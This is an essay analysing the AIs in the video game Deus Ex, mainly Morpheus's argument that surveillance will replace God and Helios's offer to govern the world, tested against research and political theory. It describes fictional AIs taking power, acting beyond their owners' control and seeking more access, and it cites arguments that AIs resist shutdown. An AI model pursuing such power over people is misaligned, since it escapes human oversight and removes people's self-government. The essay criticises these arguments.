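# Morpheus and Helios in Deus Ex and the line "God was a dream of good government"

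## The game, its writers and its four AIs

The Texas studio Ion Storm Austin made the video game *Deus Ex*, which Eidos Interactive published in June 2000. The title shortens the Latin *deus ex machina*, "a god from a machine", the old stage device of bringing on a god to settle the plot. Two of the game's characters are AI systems that talk to the player about God and government. Morpheus, a prototype surveillance system, says that people want to be watched and judged, and that machines will meet this want as God once did. It tells the player, "God was a dream of good government." Helios, a far more powerful system that appears near the end, offers to govern the world.

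Warren Spector directed the game. In *Postmortem*, his account of its development, he sums it up as "James Bond meets The X-Files" and describes a cross between a shooter, a role-playing game, an adventure game and an "immersive simulation", meaning a game that lets players forget they are playing one. The player sees the world through the eyes of JC Denton, an agent with nanotechnology built into his body, and can usually get past a problem by shooting, sneaking, hacking or talking. Austin Grossman, one of the writers, recalls in *Deus Ex at 20*, Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history, that the team expected plenty of players to miss whole chunks of each level. The Deus Ex Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, lists Morpheus as an optional encounter, so a player can finish the game without hearing the line about God, though not without meeting Helios.

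The story takes place in the 2050s. A plague called the Gray Death is killing millions, and the vaccine is scarce. Denton begins as an agent of UNATCO, a United Nations anti-terrorist force, chasing rebels who have stolen a shipment of the vaccine. He defects after learning that the plague is man-made, that the people spreading it use the vaccine to control governments, and that UNATCO works for them. Majestic 12, a secret society led by the businessman Bob Page, controls UNATCO. It broke away from the Illuminati, whose remaining members are now led by Page's former mentor, Morgan Everett. Page wants to control the world's communications as well as its medicine. All electronic traffic runs through the Aquinas Hub at Area 51, a military site in Nevada that Page controls. In the last mission, he is about to merge his mind with Helios there. Denton has to stop him and then choose among three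 futures, one of which is Helios's offer.

The player can learn how Page reads other people's messages from an email on an Area 51 computer. The fan study *Deus Ex*, a long annotated collection of the game's texts, reproduces the email. In it, an engineer checking the new compression software for the Aquinas network has found a flaw in its encryption that works like a back door. Anyone who knew of the flaw could read everything the network carries and even rewrite messages on the way. The engineer thinks the flaw is a mistake and wonders about earning some credit with Page by reporting it.

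The name Aquinas also comes up in the game's opening scene, when Page tells an ally that Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, wrote of a "City on the Hill". The fan study traces the phrase to the Gospel of Matthew. Page says that the city will soon be real and that the two of them will be its kings. "Or better than kings," he adds. "Gods." The villain's ambition thus introduces the idea of godlike rule before either AI has spoken.

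The wiki gives the year of the game's setting as 2052, as does the lead writer in a later interview. The fan study argues for 20 November 2055 or later, because a file on a clone in the Area 51 laboratory bears that date. Spector's early proposal gives only "the 2050's", and the evidence doesn't support a more precise date.

### Who wrote the AIs' lines

The lead writer was Sheldon Pacotti, a short-story writer who could also program. He told Callaham (2000), in *Interview with Sheldon Pacotti*, that he happened to send Spector a CV and a novella shortly after the studio had let its previous writer go. A programmer named Al Yarusso had built a conversation editor that let dialogue check what the player had done and trigger events in the game, and the studio had begun to think it needed a writer who could handle that logic. Twenty years later, Pacotti told Rock Paper Shotgun that he didn't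 learn the job was for a writer until half an hour into the interview. The two accounts don't quite match, but the difference isn't very important.

Pacotti joined in June 1999, a year before release. Most of the major characters already had names and sketches, and he often worked from a map with a dozen people on it, each of whom knew some fact or had some function. But the team was still revising the whole plot, and he pleaded for changes to story and character, many of which survived. Harvey Smith, the lead designer, remembers him arriving halfway through and rewriting the story in a voice that Smith doubts anyone else could have managed. He wrote most of the dialogue, which came to about 10,000 printed lines for 400 speaking parts. The hardest stretch was from October to mid-March, and because he had tendonitis, he dictated the script to voice-recognition software behind a closed door.

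Help with the writing arrived in January 2000. Pacotti told Callaham that Chris Todd wrote nearly all the text that players read in the game (notes, emails, newspapers), along with the opening and closing films. Grossman revised the dialogue of a few missions and wrote the "AI barks", the short lines that guards and passers-by call out when something happens near them. These lines are unrelated to Morpheus and Helios.

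In Vice's *2000's Cyberpunk Adventure 'Deus Ex' Really Did See the Future Coming*, Pacotti speaks of the time when he "was writing dialogue for the AI's" and names Morpheus, Daedalus, Icarus and Helios. This is his own account, given long afterwards, but it agrees with the division of labour he described in 2000. By that same division, the written notes about Morpheus in Everett's house and the film that plays if the player accepts Helios's offer are probably Todd's work. At least two people wrote all this material, which is a reason for caution in reading a single philosophy into it.

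Pacotti told Rock Paper Shotgun that he raided Spector's library for books on conspiracy theories, the US government and the National Security Agency (NSA), and that any allusions to Foucault were probably his own. Michel Foucault was a French philosopher who wrote about surveillance as a way of making people discipline themselves. His emblem for it was the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which the inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Pacotti does not say which lines he had in mind, but one possible allusion is a password that Helios gives Denton. According to GameBanshee's walkthrough *Merge with Helios AI Ending*, the login for the last computer before the merger is "icarus" and the password is "panopticon".

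### From Echelon to Helios

All four AIs descend from Echelon, a real programme that the NSA and its partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used to intercept satellite communications. Their computers picked out messages that contained listed names, numbers or words. Echelon was in the news when the game came out, and a committee of the European Parliament began an inquiry into it in July 2000.

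The writers kept the name, gave the system to the United Nations and numbered its versions. Echelon III is the old network, and Echelon IV was supposed to solve what Alex Jacobson, a UNATCO technician, calls "the old content-recognition problem". Collecting terabytes of private messages is easy enough, but somebody or something then has to work out which of them are subversive. In dialogue that the Deus Ex Wiki transcribes, Jacobson tells Denton that, according to anonymous message boards, the problem proved too hard and the government scrapped the project after wasting a great deal of money. In fact, Echelon IV worked and is also known as Daedalus.

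Everett built Morpheus, the first of the four AIs, as the prototype for Echelon IV, a data-mining system that searches large stores of records for patterns about individual people. He now keeps it in a locked room in his house in Paris, cut off from the network, and has it amuse his guests by telling them about themselves. According to the official strategy guide, its first programming came from Echelon's surveillance routines, and it remains "a bit obsessive about collecting personal data", which it receives through one-way connections.

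In one note, Everett gives a friend the door code and promises her an interesting talk. In another, he writes that Morpheus has been moody and that he cannot find the cause. Morpheus cannot help him, because a system able to simulate Morpheus would have to be orders of magnitude more complex than Morpheus. He could run a full set of tests, but he is reluctant because Morpheus might find them "unpleasant". He then reproaches himself for using a human word for something that is "obviously not human" but may, less obviously, be alive. The fan-written Deus Ex Wiki credits Morpheus with understanding human nature "with perfect clarity" on the basis of its speeches, but Everett, who built it, is not sure what it is.

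Daedalus is the finished product. Everett explains that older surveillance was "daemon-based", meaning that it relied on programs running in the background on a computer. Daedalus instead has a fragment of its code on every communication device on the planet. The NSA has had the whole Internet wired through Area 51 since the 2030s. Denton first meets Daedalus as an anonymous voice over the radio in his head, helping him break out of a Majestic 12 prison. He later learns that the voice belongs to Majestic 12's own surveillance system, and he asks Everett whether it rebelled. "More of a pattern-matching error," Everett replies. It had classified Majestic 12 as a terrorist group, along with the rebels it was supposed to be tracking. When Denton asks whether the Illuminati are also on the list, Everett says that what matters is whose enemy Daedalus is.

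The wiki expands Everett's short explanation. It says the authorities had called so many resistance groups terrorists that the category came to fit Majestic 12 too, and that nobody had built in an override. This is a sensible reconstruction, though Everett's lines don't go into this detail. In the *Deus Ex Bible*, the team's earlier background document, Daedalus notices how much people are suffering under their secret rulers, discovers that the plague is man-made and looks for a cure. The team dropped nearly all of this. If Everett is right, the Daedalus of the released game has no such conscience and is only applying its masters' definition of a terrorist to them.

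Page responds by putting Icarus on the network to drive Daedalus out. Sam Carter, UNATCO's armourer, describes Icarus as "the same system with a few modifications". The writers originally meant players to hear its voice faintly in New York, inside one of Daedalus's garbled messages. *Deus Ex/Conversation Comments*, The Cutting Room Floor's collection of notes from the script files, points out that the recording doesn't include the voice and that players first hear Icarus two chapters later.

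Everett decides to send Daedalus to attack Icarus. Jacobson says the Echelon core "was designed almost exclusively for collecting data", so he has to add ways of wiping memory and killing running processes. Everett also needs a route to Icarus through the US military networks. Denton gets him one at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where scientists who deserted Area 51 have a connection. Denton links the two AIs, and they merge to form Helios.

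Page then reveals that he had been listening to Daedalus through the Aquinas network all along. The Deus Ex Wiki takes this to mean that he intended the merger. But when Denton asks Carter about it, Carter says he would bet that Page's control is "less than absolute" if parts of Daedalus are still active. He turns out to be right, since Helios later asks for Denton instead of Page.

The names come from Greek myth. Daedalus was a craftsman who made wings, and his son Icarus flew too near the sun on them. Helios was the sun god. Morpheus was the god of dreams, so the line calling God a dream may well contain a pun.

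Earlier plans for the game had no friendly version of Helios. Spector's proposal for *Shooter*, as the project was then called, has a villain named Adam who means to take over the secret societies and offer mankind a choice: "Obey and live in an orderly world free of pain and suffering", or refuse and die. The player had to stop him. One of the proposal's models is *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer takes control of the world. Adam is a man in the proposal, although the Deus Ex Wiki describes him as an AI with its computer on a space station called Helios. His successor, Ada, was certainly an AI. According to the *Deus Ex Bible*, it "wanted to become a 'benevolent' world dictator", and the player again had to stop it. Helios has the same ambition in the finished game, but the player may agree to it.

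### What later games added

Fan encyclopedias tend to combine the original game and its later prequels into one history. *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), a prequel set in 2027, introduced Eliza Cassan, a television newsreader who turns out to be an Illuminati AI for monitoring the public and steering its opinions. A hidden email in the next game, *Deus Ex: Mankind Divided* (2016), makes Morpheus her descendant, developed from a backup copy after she went rogue.

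None of this was in the original game in 2000. Its strategy guide calls Morpheus "the first laboratory prototype for a true artificial intelligence", and TheWrap's *Deus Ex*, a press guide to the series' AIs, also says the original presented it as the first of its kind. The newer ancestry does not appear to be Pacotti's idea either. In Prima Games' *Deus Ex*, an interview from the eve of *Human Revolution*'s release, he says he helped frame that game at the beginning and worked on its script. Speaking about *Mankind Divided*, where the email appears, he told Vice before its release that he had "no insight" into the publisher's plans.

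## What Morpheus says, and whether the argument holds

The code for Morpheus's door, 8001, is in the note that Everett left for his friend Beth. The player never has to go in, but *Deus Ex Alternate Conversations Guide* (crazyrabbits, 2015) lists finding "the Echelon AI" there among several optional acts that change what Everett says to Denton.

The same note tells Beth to ignore Lucius DeBeers, who complains. Lucius, the previous head of the Illuminati, is frozen on life support in another room, and Everett has no intention of reviving him. Guests can talk to both captives, but Morpheus is the one meant to entertain them. The Deus Ex Wiki suggests that Morpheus's hazy projected face may be there to disarm visitors.

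In the notebook entry about Morpheus's moods, which the fan study *Deus Ex* reproduces, Everett also wonders whether personality is only "the tidal change in a non-linear system" and, if so, what the moon is. Morpheus cannot explain its moods any better than he can, which is a reason for caution about its explanations of everyone else.

### The conversation

Most people who quote the scene quote only one side of the argument between Morpheus and Denton. In *Humans worshipped gods, then fame, then AI*, kwertyops (2023) copies a comment from the programmers' forum Hacker News that runs Morpheus's lines together without Denton's replies, so they read like a sermon. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Participation in our own surveillance was the price of entry into heaven* (2015), a forum thread about an essay on medieval surveillance, posted the main exchange with both speakers.

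The conversation is first about Denton, who was genetically engineered. When he asks what else Morpheus knows about him, it answers, "Everything that can be known." It tells him that an unplanned organism is a question that nature asks and death answers, and that he is another kind of question. It also says it has been instructed to amuse visitors with information about themselves.

Denton says he sees nothing amusing about spying on people. Morpheus replies that people feel pleasure when they are watched, and that it has recorded their smiles as it tells them who they are. Denton says that some people don't understand the dangers of indiscriminate surveillance, which accepts that the guests smile but implies that they shouldn't. Morpheus answers that God once satisfied the need to be observed and understood, and that data mining can now provide "the same functionality", but it doesn't discuss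 the dangers.

Denton then makes his best objection, that electronic surveillance might inspire fear and obedience, but hardly reverence. Morpheus answers that the gods were "apparitions of observation, judgment, and punishment" and that any other feelings about them were secondary. The reply is clever because Denton has just conceded fear and obedience, which Morpheus considers the substance of religion.

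Denton tries again, saying that nobody will ever worship software peering through a camera. Morpheus says that human beings always worship something. They first worshipped gods, then fame, which it defines as the observation and judgment of others, and next they will worship the self-aware systems they have built. Denton says that Morpheus underestimates humankind's love of freedom. Morpheus replies that "the individual desires judgment," and that without this desire groups could not hold together and there would be no civilisation.

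Denton has no more lines in the transcript. Morpheus goes on to say that people created civilisation because they needed to belong to some larger order of structure and meaning. It then says "God was a dream of good government" and predicts that people will soon have their God and will make it with their own hands. It also describes itself as the prototype of a much larger system. The prediction comes true, in a sense, when Helios appears. Nobody in the scene answers the line about God, which may be partly why it sounds so final.

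The game also contains a more ordinary argument for watching everyone. In a bulletin that the fan study reproduces, the UNATCO agent Anna Navarre calls for cameras at every intersection, computer analysis of every phone call and letter, and an all-electronic economy whose records the authorities can search for suspicious activity. She argues that one maniac with a home-made microbe could wipe out a city, and that under surveillance people could sleep with their doors open, which she calls "the tranquil dream of every free civilization". Navarre's case depends on results, so a critic could ask whether the cameras prevent attacks and what they cost. Morpheus instead says that people want to be watched for its own sake. If that were true, the usual complaint that surveillance violates people's wishes would fail.

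Pacotti's own views were more modest than his character's, and he took the database more seriously as a forecast than the machine god. He told Vice that a database with "total awareness" of human activity had seemed plausible to him, given the web crawlers of the time and what he called a universal hunger for information. He expected lives to become public, but the appetite for data among governments, companies and ordinary social media users surprised him. Even as he wrote the part, he doubted that AI would take the form of a humanlike mind.

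### The argument in steps

Morpheus never sets its reasoning out in order. Its lines fit together roughly like this:

1. People want someone to observe, understand and judge them.
2. Groups hold together only because their members have this want, so civilisation depends on it.
3. Gods satisfied the want, because believers imagined them watching, judging and punishing.
4. People always worship whatever satisfies the want, and they have already moved on once, from gods to fame.
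5. Machines will be able to watch and judge everyone, all the time.
6. Therefore people will build such a machine and treat it as their God.

The line about good government adds a theory of what believers wanted. On this reading, God is an imagined ruler who sees everything and judges fairly, while human rulers miss crimes, punish the wrong people and favor their friends. People who longed for divine justice were therefore longing for a competent and honest state, and they placed it in heaven because they had never seen one on earth. The word "dream" covers both the wish and the fact that it was never fulfilled. The philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841) that people project the best of human nature onto God, and Morpheus says something similar about the best of human politics.

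As history, this is one-sided, because belief in God helped people put up with bad government as well as imagine a better one. The essay discussed on MetaFilter quotes John of Salisbury, who wrote around 1159 that even the worst tyrants were "ministers of God", sent to punish the wicked and correct the good.

The six steps also don't support the word "good" in the line. They cover watching and judging, but not fairness, so a machine could satisfy all of them and still be a terrible ruler. To get from "people will accept it as a God" to "it will be a good government", Morpheus also has to assume that whatever watches everyone will judge them well, and it gives no argument for that.

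### Being understood and being monitored

Morpheus treats being "observed", "understood" and "judged" as one need, but a person can easily want one without the others. Someone may badly want a friend to understand them without wanting the friend to log their phone calls. One commenter in the MetaFilter thread made the religious version of this point, asking about a person who wants God to know them "in the full-blown medieval sense" but has no interest in being known by the state.

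Another commenter brought up confession. Canon 21 of the Fourth Lateran Council (1215) required believers to confess, but it also ruled that a priest who revealed a confessed sin would lose his office and do penance in a strict monastery for the rest of his life. So the medieval church, which claimed to act for an all-seeing God, still thought people needed a promise of secrecy before they would let another human being know everything about them. Data-mining systems come with no such promise, and they are usually built to pass on what they find.

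The guests' smiles are also poor evidence that they enjoy surveillance. Everett's guests know what Morpheus is, have come to be entertained and can leave whenever they like. They are hearing about themselves from an attentive listener, which most people enjoy. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual sketches based on a personality test. They rated the accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but all of them had received the same sketch, which he had put together largely from an astrology book. Morpheus's files are presumably more accurate, but Forer's students were pleased to be told who they were even though he had neither watched nor understood them.

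Workplaces offer a better test, since people don't take jobs in order to be watched. In *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples of workers and found that monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1) and slightly higher stress (0.11), but had no relation to performance (−0.01). In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues drew on 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers in total. They also found more stress and no gain in performance, though workers had better attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less invasive.

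These effects are small and don't suggest that monitored people are miserable. An employer is also a particular kind of watcher, one who can dismiss you. Still, satisfaction goes down slightly, when it should go up if people enjoyed being watched for its own sake.

Social media is the stronger evidence for Morpheus's argument, and it surprised Pacotti. Billions of people voluntarily publish their lives, but they seem to want an audience. They choose the photograph and hope for a kind response, and many of them object when they learn what the company has recorded about them in the background.

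### Watching, gods and cooperation

The claim that groups need members who desire judgment is harder to test, because nobody can run a civilisation without that desire and see what happens. Researchers have tested two related claims, that people behave better when they feel watched and that belief in watchful gods helped large societies form.

Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) reported the best-known experiment on the first in *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*. For ten weeks, they alternated pictures of eyes and flowers above the honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. Later work has given the idea less support. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) reported two meta-analyses, each covering more than twenty experiments, and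 found no increase in generosity. *Do "Watching Eyes" Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) looked instead at misconduct such as littering and theft. Across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, pictures of eyes cut the risk of misconduct by about 35%. Together, these results suggest that feeling watched may restrain people somewhat but doesn't make them generous. A picture is also a weak substitute for a real observer, so these studies provide little evidence of how people respond to one.

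Even a large effect would not show that people desire judgment, as Morpheus claims. Someone who leaves the biscuits alone because of a pair of painted eyes is avoiding judgment, not desiring it. A group can hold together without that desire, as long as its members care what happens when others catch them. Morpheus's reply to Denton about freedom is weakest here. People can love freedom and dislike being judged but still adjust their behaviour to their neighbours' judgment, as people in most villages do.

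Surveillance may also affect character. In *Surveillance and Morality*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier quotes an essay which concludes that surveillance can reinforce good habits until they become second nature, but can also hinder moral development by hiding the ideal of "genuinely disinterested action". The essay gives no data to support its argument. If it is right, a society that relied on universal surveillance might raise fewer people who would behave decently without it.

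There is some evidence for what Morpheus says about gods. In *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) had 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, privately divide coins between recipients. Those who thought their god knew more about human thoughts and deeds, and punished more, gave more to distant strangers of the same religion. These results are correlations and concern generosity towards fellow believers, but they involve observation and punishment, the features of gods that Morpheus picks out.

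Researchers disagree more about whether such gods came before large societies. Whitehouse and colleagues (2019), in *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods throughout World History*, used records on 414 societies over 10,000 years and concluded that moralizing gods, meaning gods who punish wrongdoing between people, appeared only after societies had grown large and complex. In their reply, *Treatment of Missing Data Determined Conclusions Regarding Moralizing Gods* (2021), Beheim and colleagues pointed out that about 60% of the entries had no evidence either way about such gods, and that the original analysis had counted all of these as "absent". Early societies leave few written records, so this made the gods look late. When Beheim's team removed the assumption, the order reversed, though they doubted that the data could settle the question. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper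 in 2021. They later published a reanalysis with revised data, *Testing the Big Gods Hypothesis with Global Historical Data*, and again found that complexity came first.

If they are right, large societies long held together without a watchful god, and the watching must have come from relatives, neighbours and officials. Morpheus could accept this, since it says only that people desire judgment and that God was one source of it. But belief in God would then have come late in civilisation, which is awkward for a theory that explains so much by the wish for a divine ruler. If the gods came first, that would fit both Morpheus's account and the view that frightened people are easier to organise equally well.

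### From gods to fame to machines

The step from gods to fame is the oddest part of the argument. Believers worship the god who watches them, whereas a celebrity is worshipped by the crowd that watches. Morpheus avoids this difficulty by defining fame as other people's observation and judgment, which makes the crowd the new god and the person posing for it the worshipper. This is an interesting description of vanity, but calling it the successor of religion is a stretch, because religion and fame have existed side by side for as long as there have been records of either. Greek heroes and Roman emperors pursued fame while their cities sacrificed to the gods, and billions of people today have both a religion and a favourite singer.

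The claim that humans "always" worship is also hard to prove wrong. If caring about other people's opinion counts as worship, the claim is true of everyone but has no bearing on machines. Denton, though, means reverence for something greater than oneself, and plenty of people seem to live without that. On his definition, a single supposed change in all of history in what people worship is also weak evidence for predicting the next.

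### Seeing everything and judging well

Even if Morpheus is right that people want to be judged and that machines will be able to watch everybody, a complete record of what someone did isn't enough to judge them. Judgment also requires an account of what their actions meant and a standard to measure them against.

The game's plot illustrates this. Perfect footage of the rebels stealing the vaccine would have looked the same to Denton before and after he changed sides. Some of what changed his mind was further information, which a better surveillance system might have supplied. But the system would still have needed a standard for judging whether it is a crime to steal medicine from people who use it to control governments, and no amount of footage could provide one. Daedalus took its standard from its owners' definition of a terrorist, and by that definition it classified them as terrorists.

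Believers never had to check whether God was just, because they assumed that he was. A machine has only the standard of justice its makers manage to put into it. Unlike an imagined ruler, it also has a physical location, a power supply and people with access to it, so someone can take it over. By the time Denton reaches Area 51, Bob Page is very close to taking over Helios.

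## Helios and the offer to govern the world

Everett wants Daedalus to destroy Icarus, but the two systems merge to form Helios. Daedalus gets as far as "I am...", and a writer's note in the script, from the collection at The Cutting Room Floor, calls for the next two lines to dissolve into static, but the recording has none. In dialogue from the Deus Ex Wiki, Gary Savage, who leads the scientists at Vandenberg, says that he doesn't know what Everett was expecting to accomplish on a network that Area 51 watches.

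Page assumes that Helios will be his. But when Denton reaches it inside Area 51, Helios tells him, "I do not wish to wait for Bob Page." A theory on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling devices, is that Helios combined Daedalus's orders to identify threats to world order with Icarus's orders to establish a new one, and so identified Page as a threat to the new order.

Helios's own explanation is more practical. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* quotes it as saying that "with human understanding and network access" it and Denton can administer the world. Any human mind might supply the understanding, even Page's. Network access requires someone to release the uplink locks elsewhere in the base, and Denton is there and able to do it. He may simply be the first suitable person to arrive.

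### The case for ruling

Helios begins by telling Denton to release the locks. Denton asks why it wants to rule the world and says there must be a human being behind its ambition. Helios answers that it should be in charge because it has no ambition. It says human beings are full of ambition, and their quarrels have brought them closer to destroying themselves.

Denton replies that in a democracy the struggle for power can be peaceful and even useful, because it makes ideas compete, and that Helios only wants to stop the process. Helios answers that people invented checks and balances because they had noticed they were unfit to govern themselves. They had no computers, so they arranged themselves into a crude machine for making decisions. Helios says it is a better machine for the same job, with no people among its parts. Denton says people may not be perfect, but a program with a voice is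 hardly the answer to the world's problems. Helios says it has a directive to make the world safe and prosperous, and that Denton will give it the means. Denton says he'll think about it.

nulltheorem, in *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an essay comparing Helios with the vengeful computer in a Harlan Ellison story, calls Helios's argument coherent and judges that neither side defeats the other. That seems fair, but one of Denton's questions never gets an answer. He wanted to know who gave Helios its directive, and it only tells him what the directive is.

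Helios has already started governing. According to PC Gamer, it has ordered the Hong Kong police to clear the roadblocks and has outlawed the triads, the city's criminal societies. The ban includes the Luminous Path, a triad that is on Denton's side and works with Tracer Tong, the Hong Kong technologist advising him, so it is less sensible than it sounds. Daedalus once classed its own masters with the rebels they were hunting, and Helios seems to sort people just as coarsely.

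nulltheorem thinks Helios waits for Denton because it knows that it lacks "the capacity to want the right things". But Helios can't open the locks by itself, so it has little choice about waiting. In Hong Kong, where it had the means to act, it acted.

If Denton comes back and agrees, Helios sounds different. In the closing film it says that it has existed in isolation, "Pure. Disconnected. Alone. Stagnant." Denton asks what will happen to him, and it replies, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." The University of Warwick's *Shoot, Strafe, Soliloquy*, an essay on storytelling in games, opens with that reply and the next sentence, in which Helios says they can choose to lead humanity "away from this darkness". The speech is moving, but Helios doesn't tell Denton whether he will survive as a separate person or who will win if they disagree. The tone may have changed because the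 scenes probably had different writers, Chris Todd for the film and Pacotti for the earlier conversation.

### Three answers to who should govern

Denton has two other offers. *Script* (2011), an essay on the writing of *Human Revolution*, points out that the original game spreads the decision over the whole Area 51 level, and that when the player starts working towards one ending, the supporters of the others call in to object. In *Human Revolution*, the player picks an ending by pressing a button in a single room.

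Tong wants Denton to blow up the Aquinas Hub and end global communications. He argues that as long as technology has a global reach, "someone will have the world in ..." and killing Page would only make room for the next person. He expects a dark age of city-states and craftsmen, with government on a scale that citizens can understand. To destroy the hub, Denton has to cut the coolant to the reactors, disable the safety systems and start a meltdown.

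Everett wants Page dead and the equipment intact, so that he and Denton can rule in secret as the Illuminati always have. When Denton asks whether it isn't time to end the tyranny for everyone, Everett replies that there is such a thing as "a compassionate conspiracy". A blunter message from Everett, heard only by players who skipped that conversation, says "We can put this planet back together any way we like."

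Tong, Everett and Helios disagree about what was wrong with Page's power. Tong objects that anyone could have so much of it, Everett objects that the wrong man had it, and Helios objects that a human being had it at all. None of them proposes an election. Denton defends democracy to Helios, but the game gives him no way to restore it. Tong's city-states might come closest.

PC Gamer's writers also disagreed. John Walker chose Tong because he took the game to be about the evils of capitalism and thought that wiping out technological communication was the only way to restore equality. But TV Tropes' *YMMV / Deus Ex* points out that Tong has spent much of the game working towards a cure for the plague, and his plan would destroy the infrastructure needed to distribute the cure.

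Tony Ellis chose the Illuminati. He wanted "human beings to control human destiny", flaws included, and thought it naive to expect a dark age to make people more equal. He quoted Orson Welles's remark in *The Third Man* that Italy under the Borgias had bloodshed and the Renaissance, while Switzerland had five hundred years of peace and produced the cuckoo clock. Welles's character is a racketeer who sells diluted penicillin, and he is making excuses for himself. That makes the remark an awkward defense of secret rulers in a story about people who control a vaccine. Under Everett's plan, the human beings in control would be a small committee, and everyone else would have no more say than under Helios.

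Tom Francis chose Helios. "Only two things can go wrong with a dictator - stupidity or evil," he wrote, adding that Helios isn't stupid and he isn't evil. He reasoned that Helios can get everything except desire from its databanks, so it needs a person to work out what is good and bad, and "better me than Everett or Page". (A fourth writer chose the dance party that players can unlock with a cheat code.)

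### Stupidity, evil and ambition

Francis's argument is funny, and better than it looks. If the merger combines an excellent mind with a decent conscience, it is hard at first to see what could go wrong.

One problem is that clever and decent people disagree. During a plague, lifting roadblocks lets through both food and infection, and intelligence can't settle how much risk to accept for how much freedom. Walker, Ellis and Francis had all played the same game, but each wanted a different world. A dictator imposes one person's answer on everyone, and Denton has no particular claim to be that person except that he reached Helios.

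Dictators also make mistakes that nobody can force them to correct. The economist Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) discusses the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which killed tens of millions of people. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Helios reads everyone's messages and might have known the real figures, but better information would not have been enough. Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him in 1959 that the policy was failing, and Mao dismissed him and carried on because nobody could force him to stop. Francis could reply that this was stupidity or evil too, but if those words cover every bad decision, they don't help anyone choose a ruler beforehand.

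The claim about ambition has a similar weakness. Helios may not desire power for its own sake, but power would help it carry out its directive to make the world safe and prosperous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off unless their designers take care to prevent it. Helios fits this description, since the first thing it asks for is more access. People living under it would have little reason to care whether it wanted power for itself or to help them.

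Nobody knows what Helios means by "safe". It inherited its purposes from Daedalus and Icarus, surveillance systems that served secret societies. Denton's conscience might correct those purposes, but then the outcome depends entirely on a merger whose terms he never learns.

Helios is half right about democratic checks. The University of Groningen's *Human Nature, Government and Individual Rights* explains that the American founders James Madison and Alexander Hamilton thought people capable of reason and fairness but prone to passion, intolerance and greed, and designed their institutions accordingly. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 51* covers the essay in which Madison grants that if angels governed, no controls on government would be necessary.

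So Helios has to be an angel, and people need a way to find out whether it is. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, raises the same problem about real hopes for a superintelligent machine, asking how anyone can be sure that the new God will be benevolent. Madison avoided relying on anyone's goodness. He made dependence on the people "the primary control on the government" and added other controls in case it failed. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, meaning that officials who want power will stop one another from taking too much. Helios thinks ambition disqualifies human beings from governing, but Madison's scheme uses ambition to limit power. A single ruler without rivals has nothing to hold it back, however modest its character.

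Checks also help governments learn. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, calls the system an "architecture for learning" because of its open-ended approach to the tasks of government. When nobody knows in advance which policies are right, courts and elections give people regular chances to point out mistakes. Helios treats courts and elections as slow ways to reach an answer, and it would remove them along with the delays.

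*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, suggests a further objection. It argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI systems take over that work, governments can ignore the public, even if no machine ever seizes power. Helios promises a decision-making system without people in it and presents this as an advantage. The danger can also arise without an offer like the one Denton gets, because people who hand over one decision at a time may never be asked for their consent.

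The best defence of Francis's choice is that Page is about to become a god and Denton would be a better one, but Denton can also stop Page in either of the other endings. In principle, he could also keep much of the benefit by using Helios as an adviser and leaving the decisions with people who can lose their jobs, though the game doesn't offer that option.

### The line from Voltaire

Each ending closes with a quotation. Tong's ending uses Kahlil Gibran's line that people who once obeyed kings now kneel only to truth. Everett's uses Satan's line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven," so the writers seem to have had doubts about the Illuminati. The merger ending uses Voltaire's line "If there were no god, it would be necessary to invent him."

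The line comes from a verse letter that Voltaire wrote in 1768 to the anonymous author of *The Three Impostors*, a book that called Moses, Jesus and Muhammad frauds. Voltaire had spent years attacking the church, but he thought this author had gone too far. In the poem, he argues that belief in God holds society together, restrains the wicked and gives the just some hope. Voltaire believed in God and wasn't suggesting that anyone should invent one. When he repeated the line in a letter of 1770, he added that all nature cries out that God exists.

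The line is much more literal after the merger. Morpheus predicted that people would make their God with their own hands, and Denton has now helped to do it. Voltaire and Morpheus also give God the same role, that of a judge who sees and punishes. nulltheorem finds the ending hopeful because this invented god contains a human being who chose to be there.

But Voltaire's poem goes on to warn kings that if they oppress him and ignore the tears of the innocent, his avenger is in heaven, and they should learn to tremble. His God is useful because he stands above the government, whereas Helios would be the government, leaving anyone it wronged with no higher judge to appeal to. Daedalus arguably came closer to what Voltaire wanted when it classified the people in power as terrorists.

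### The sequel and the designers' own view

*Deus Ex: Invisible War*, the 2003 sequel, combines parts of all three endings. Harvey Smith, who directed it, thought the combination was more interesting than any single ending. According to the game's official guide, as quoted by the Deus Ex Wiki, Denton destroyed the communications network, merged with Helios and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati, but the merger went wrong and left him in a coma-like state. The loss of the network caused a worldwide collapse. In PC Gamer's summary, corporations filled the gap instead of Tong's self-governing towns, and the Illuminati survived by secretly running two organisations that people thought were rivals.

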